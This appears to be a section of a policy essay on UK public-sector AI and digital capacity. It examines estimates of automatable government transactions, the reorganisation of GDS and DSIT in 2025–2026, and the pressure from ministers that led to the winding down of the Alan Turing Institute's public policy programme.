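The authors expected productivity to be AI's main benefit. They wrote that central government completes about a billion transactions with the public each year, around 120 million of them "highly automatable". The figures come from *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), a study by Margetts's programme at the Turing that she co-authored. The study listed 377 online services and estimated that they handled 965 million transactions a year, more than 600 million of which were checks on whether a vehicle was taxed. The researchers had recorded volumes for 118 services, which covered about 90 per cent of all transactions, and estimated the rest mainly from visits to web pages.

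They then picked out the 201 services in which officials have to make a decision, such as whether to issue a passport. These handled 143 million transactions. For each service, a researcher read the public web page, worked out what officials would have to do, and chose matching tasks from an international list of 193. The team classed each task as routine or non-routine and gave the service a score:

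automatability = routine tasks ÷ all tasks

A service counted as highly automatable if it scored at least 0.75. Highly automatable services handled 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions, or 120 million.

The score treats all tasks as equally long, because the researchers had no data on how much time each one took. A permit application with eight tasks, six of them routine, would score 0.75 and count as highly automatable. But if each routine task takes one minute and each of the other two takes twelve, automating all the routine tasks would save the official only six minutes out of 30.

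The researchers worked from public documents, without help from the departments, and did not measure how much of the work was already automated. They took their definition of routine from research on older computers, where it meant work that a programmer could express as explicit rules. Ordinary software could do much of that work, so the 120 million figure does not specifically measure what AI makes possible. The figure is probably too low in other respects, because it leaves out councils, the NHS and the upkeep of existing claims, and because large language models can now handle many tasks scored as hard to automate.

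None of this is a measured saving. Straub and colleagues assumed a saving of one minute on each of the 120 million transactions and calculated that it would free about two million hours a year, or 1,200 years of full-time work. That is equivalent to about a quarter of 1 per cent of the civil service. To measure a saving, a department would have to time the work before and after introducing AI, include the time staff spend checking and correcting the results, and see what they did with the hours they gained. Margetts and her co-authors said that public services were "in no state for job cuts", so under their plan the benefit would have to be faster or better services rather than a smaller wage bill.

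They also quoted a much larger estimate of £40 billion a year across the public sector, made by the Tony Blair Institute and an AI company. The MPs who reported in June 2026 were sceptical of such numbers. They listed the government's own figure, a "supposed" £45 billion a year from digitisation, under the heading of hype, and said such over-optimism confused and demoralised civil servants.

### The merger and the move to DSIT

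Labour moved the central teams into DSIT and in 2025 merged GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI into an enlarged GDS. In the interview with Pearson, which took place after she left the Turing in June 2025, Margetts credited Labour with recognising the need for central expertise and creating a "strong" digital centre, with wider responsibilities than the old GDS. But she thought it would be hard to spread good practice across the public sector, and said that ministers must consider where else to build expertise, including among regulators. She complained that discussion always centred on productivity gains, and asked "what about what you need to invest?"

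The MPs were harsher in June 2026. They welcomed the ambition but found no clear plan for achieving it and no overall measures of progress. They said disruption from GDS's move to DSIT had left delivery "hamstrung". They asked for an urgent review of its remit, a Cabinet-level minister for digital transformation, and a Government Chief Digital Officer to run GDS as a permanent secretary, one rank above the director-general in the 2024 plan. The higher rank makes sense if the head of GDS has to persuade other permanent secretaries to change how their departments work.

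These findings support Margetts's view that putting the teams together was only a beginning. They don't show that the merger was a mistake, because the enlarged GDS was less than 18 months old and a reorganisation usually causes disruption before it brings any benefit.

### The break-up of DSIT

GDS had little more time to settle before the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS would join an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. A prime ministerial adviser would support a new AI Taskforce there.

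This divided what the 2024 plan was meant to bring together. For example, an AI tool for benefit claims depends on data, identity checks and old systems, which GDS handles, but another department now leads on getting officials to use AI. The announcement did not mention the Incubator for AI, whose work falls on both sides of the split. A comment piece, Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026), called the abolition "baffling" in terms of digital transformation. Two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, as the MPs' committee chair, Chi Onwurah, complained in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

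There is a reasonable case for part of the change, because the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister than DSIT was and may find it easier to get other departments to cooperate. Margetts had also asked for a stronger centre. The same reasoning applies to GDS, but GDS went to a department that also handles broadcasting, telecoms, online safety and sport.

GDS has changed departments twice in about two years. Each move takes up managers' time and leaves staff unsure who sets their priorities, and the MPs had already found that the first one delayed the work. Any reform that begins by rearranging teams, including Margetts's, faces this problem. By 2026, giving GDS more authority where it was might have achieved more than moving it to a more suitable department.

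The break-up also weakened parliamentary scrutiny. In September the MPs' committee went back to its old name, the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). It kept pressing ministers about its June report, and in October it published an account of their reply, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

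Ministers agreed to write a strategy for ending vendor lock-in, partly by building government's own capacity, which is close to what Margetts had been asking for since 2019. They promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on legacy systems. They would not say whether they would use the break clause in the Palantir contract, and did not respond to the proposal for a Chief Digital Officer. They also said that government's financial systems do not allow them to publish annual figures for digital spending. Without those figures, nobody can check the promised productivity gains against what they cost, or answer Margetts's question about how much government needs to invest.

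## Public research institutes and the case of the Alan Turing Institute

Margetts wants government to use outside experts as well as its own specialists. The last part of the 2024 plan concerned researchers in universities and public institutes, who Margetts and colleagues hope will give "independent, neutral advice". These researchers have no product to sell, so they can advise a council against buying one. They also don't work for a minister, which should make it easier for them to say that a policy is failing.

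They can also study problems that no company has much reason to solve. Better health may improve children's results at school, for example, so spending on health may also help education. Margetts and her co-authors think models of such links could help government divide the £1.2 trillion it spends each year. A good model would benefit everyone, but it would be hard to build a business on it. At the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2019, an MP asked whether academics could instead work with government through the companies that universities set up to sell their ideas. Margetts replied that this was "very difficult" for research on how to make government better.

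### Inside government and at arm's length

A data scientist employed by a department knows its systems and can see its confidential data, but has a boss who may not want bad news. The AI Security Institute is a research unit within government that tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them. The Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, is a charity, founded in 2015 in partnership with leading universities. Alex Chalmers, one of its critics, pointed out in UnHerd (2025) that ministers don't choose its chair or chief executive. Its main funder is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes public money for research.

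The department's data scientist and the AI Security Institute's staff count as in-house expertise, but the Turing's researchers do not. The Turing did not fully employ many of its own experts either. According to a critical essay, *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), academics who became Turing fellows or led programmes kept their main affiliation with a university. Margetts herself remained a professor at Oxford.

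An outside institute can still add to state capacity, but only if someone in government knows what to ask it and can judge the answer. It can't run a department's systems or make the department's decisions. Under Margetts's plan, research partners therefore supplement in-house staff rather than replace them.

The AI Security Institute has nothing to sell, although it needs companies' cooperation to test models they have not yet released. It is not independent of ministers, and its job is narrower than the Turing's was. A council choosing child-protection software needs to know how well the product works on local families, which it can't learn from tests of the world's most powerful models.

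### What the Public Policy Programme did

The Turing launched its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 with Margetts as director. She said then that AI could be "technically daunting for government", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018). *AI for policy* (Dorobantu and Margetts, 2021) reported that the programme had more than 70 researchers and had helped more than 80 public bodies. By 2023, she told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, it had worked with more than 100.

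A member of her team wrote the government's official guidance on the ethical use of AI in the public sector. Its four principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Under the guidance, officials should also involve people who know the field in checking whether the data match the population the system will cover. For a child-protection tool, that would mean asking an experienced social worker whether the families in the company's data resemble the families in the area.

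The programme also worked with the Information Commissioner's Office on guidance about how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. This guidance probably carried more weight than ordinary academic advice because a regulator backed it. The Turing worked with Ofcom, the communications regulator, to analyse tweets about Premier League footballers, and found that seven in ten of the players had received abuse. The institute also lists a 2020 ethics review among the programme's impacts. The review recommended caution in using machine learning in children's social care, advice that a company selling such tools would have little reason to pay for.

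There is less evidence that any of this changed what officials did. The institute's list is mostly publications, surveys and partnerships. In December 2024 the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation, adopted the Turing's method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, which is probably the most substantial item. This shows that an outside body valued the work, but not that anyone has since changed or abandoned a system because of it. The figure of 100 public bodies also doesn't show how much help each received.

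Margetts gave the Lords a reason to doubt that officials could follow the ethics guidance in full. To check whether people have been left out, officials need to know who lacks digital access, and nobody in government collected central data on that. She said somebody should, "to make that guidance come true". In the survey quoted in her 2024 plan, most staff did not feel they had clear guidance on generative AI, but that technology was newer than the ethics guidance, so the survey does not directly test that guidance. A better test would be to count how many AI projects were altered or stopped in departments that used the guidance and in similar departments that did not.

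### Tenders that shut researchers out

Margetts complained to MPs in 2019 that government had "a problem with working with the research community". Only private companies could bid for work under the GovTech Catalyst, a £20 million fund for new technology in public services. She wanted researchers to compete with them on equal terms.

Her other example was a tender from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In late November 2018, the department invited bids to study the adoption of AI across government. Her programme was keen to bid until it read the specification, which required the winner to hold seven workshops in January and February and report on them in March. That is almost a workshop a week, with hardly any time beforehand to decide what to ask and whom to invite. Margetts said this was no way to produce rigorous evidence.

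She was defending her own programme's interests, and half admitted it when she said that "as the academic on the panel" she was allowed to make the point. Departments do sometimes need an answer within weeks. But a timetable like this favours consultancies with staff ready to start, and the department would mainly learn what people said at workshops rather than whether AI had worked where it was tried.

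In 2024 Margetts and her co-authors suggested a government innovation fund, or new ways for departments to pay for joint work with universities and research institutes. They also suggested that UKRI could match its funding calls to the research questions that departments publish. This would make the research more useful to officials, but also give departments more influence over what researchers study. Departments are unlikely to publish questions about whether their ministers' preferred policies were mistakes, so researchers would need some money for questions that no department has asked if their advice is to be independent.

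### The pressure to change course

In 2024 a panel of outside experts reviewed the Turing for EPSRC. The panel found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024). Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive, noted in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that the panel had recommended five more years of funding. UKRI agreed to provide £100 million over that period.

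A year later, in July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair that its non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support a focus on defence, national security and the UK's own AI capabilities (Computer Weekly, *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, reports that Kyle also suggested new leadership and said that future government funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out.

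On 14 August Chalmers wrote that ministers had no direct power over the Turing, and that its leaders had told staff they did not plan to change its focus. The next day the leaders publicly agreed to "step up" its defence work, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported. Chalmers was right about the minister's formal powers, but the threat to funding was enough to make the leaders agree.

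Innes announced her resignation in September. In October the institute launched a new programme covering defence, national security, health and the environment. By then it had closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction.

UKRI published another review in April 2026. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The minister had asked for a new direction only nine months earlier, so the finding on alignment is less damning than it sounds. In late November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive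 progress".

### What became of the programme

Margetts left in June 2025, a month before Kyle's letter. By early September her co-director, Dorobantu, had also left, and a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its view of the programme's potential closure. Lord Vallance, answering for DSIT, neither confirmed nor denied that it was closing. He said that the Turing was consulting on a plan to concentrate on fewer projects, and that it was an independent organisation handling the matter internally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). But in another answer on Parallel Parliament the day before, he had said that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision. So the government was helping to set the institute's direction while leaving the institute to answer for the consequences.

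The programme appears to have ended in the form Margetts led, although the institute does not seem to have announced a closure. After Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders allegedly told staff that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The programme's web pages were still online in 2026, but the latest impact they listed was from February 2025, and public policy was not among the four research areas in the site's main menu. In March 2026 two senior members moved to LSE's Data Science Institute: Florian Ostmann, who had led the programme's work on AI governance, and Chris Thomas, who had led a project on whether regulators were ready for AI.

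Some related work may continue at the Turing. George Williamson, who became chief executive in May 2026, reportedly wants its work on national resilience to include spotting disinformation from foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*). The policy programme had also studied online misinformation, but Williamson's aim is national security.

Margetts does not discuss the institute's troubles or her reasons for leaving in her interview with Pearson, who asked only what Alan Turing would have thought of modern AI. She is now a senior adviser at LSE. When Ostmann and Thomas moved there, she said they brought "exactly the expertise needed" for its new forum on AI and the social sciences (LSE, 2026).

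### Was the Turing worth defending?

Chalmers argues that the Turing was slow to see the importance of large language models and was distracted by politicised debates about ethics. He thinks more highly of its defence team, which worked separately from the rest of the institute, recruited people from outside universities and dealt directly with the security services. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the whole institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". In August 2025 some staff complained to the Charity Commission about other problems, alleging that leaders had misused public money and created a toxic culture. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the commission had opened a compliance case, which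 does not establish that the complaints were true.

*How not to build an AI Institute* traces the problems to the Turing's founding, when EPSRC ended up "outsourcing the institute to the universities". Margetts makes a similar complaint about government computing. In both cases, a public body wanted a capability but not the long-term responsibility for running it, so it gave the job to organisations with other priorities.

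Defenders of a broader institute did not deny that the Turing had problems. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, had no objection in principle to defence work but said the government was using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He thought the country needed a body that could give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. A member of staff called a single focus "too narrow", because AI is useful for many other national priorities.

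The critics make a good case for reforming the Turing, but poor governance is not a reason to prefer one subject to another. Kyle wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Research on how councils should test AI tools could meet that standard as well as defence research does, and perhaps more easily, since arms companies already have a reason to develop military AI. The stronger argument for narrowing the focus is that the £100 million works out at £20 million a year, which is not much to spread across health, the environment, defence and public policy. But neither the 2024 panel's complaint about governance nor the 2026 finding on value for money was specifically about Margetts's programme.

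### Depending on government money

The Turing's legal independence gave its policy work little protection. It was only about a year into a five-year funding deal when Kyle made future money conditional on a new focus. DSIT defended this by saying that the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", so government should have some say in its future. That is reasonable, but ministers can expect less independent advice from a body whose budget they can threaten. Money from several departments, regulators and charities would make such a body less vulnerable to any one minister, although it would then have more funders to please.

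The knowledge is still available, since Ostmann and Thomas can advise regulators from LSE and officials can read the guidance. But somebody has to keep the guidance up to date, and government can't assign people at LSE to do that the way it could assign its own staff.

Government has more control over researchers' work when it employs them directly, but the researchers still depend on ministers' priorities. In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, more than the Turing's five-year settlement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers were worried about cyberattacks and about security incidents during companies' tests of their models, which are the kind of risks the institute studies. Advice to councils on buying software is not as urgent to ministers, though far more officials may need it.
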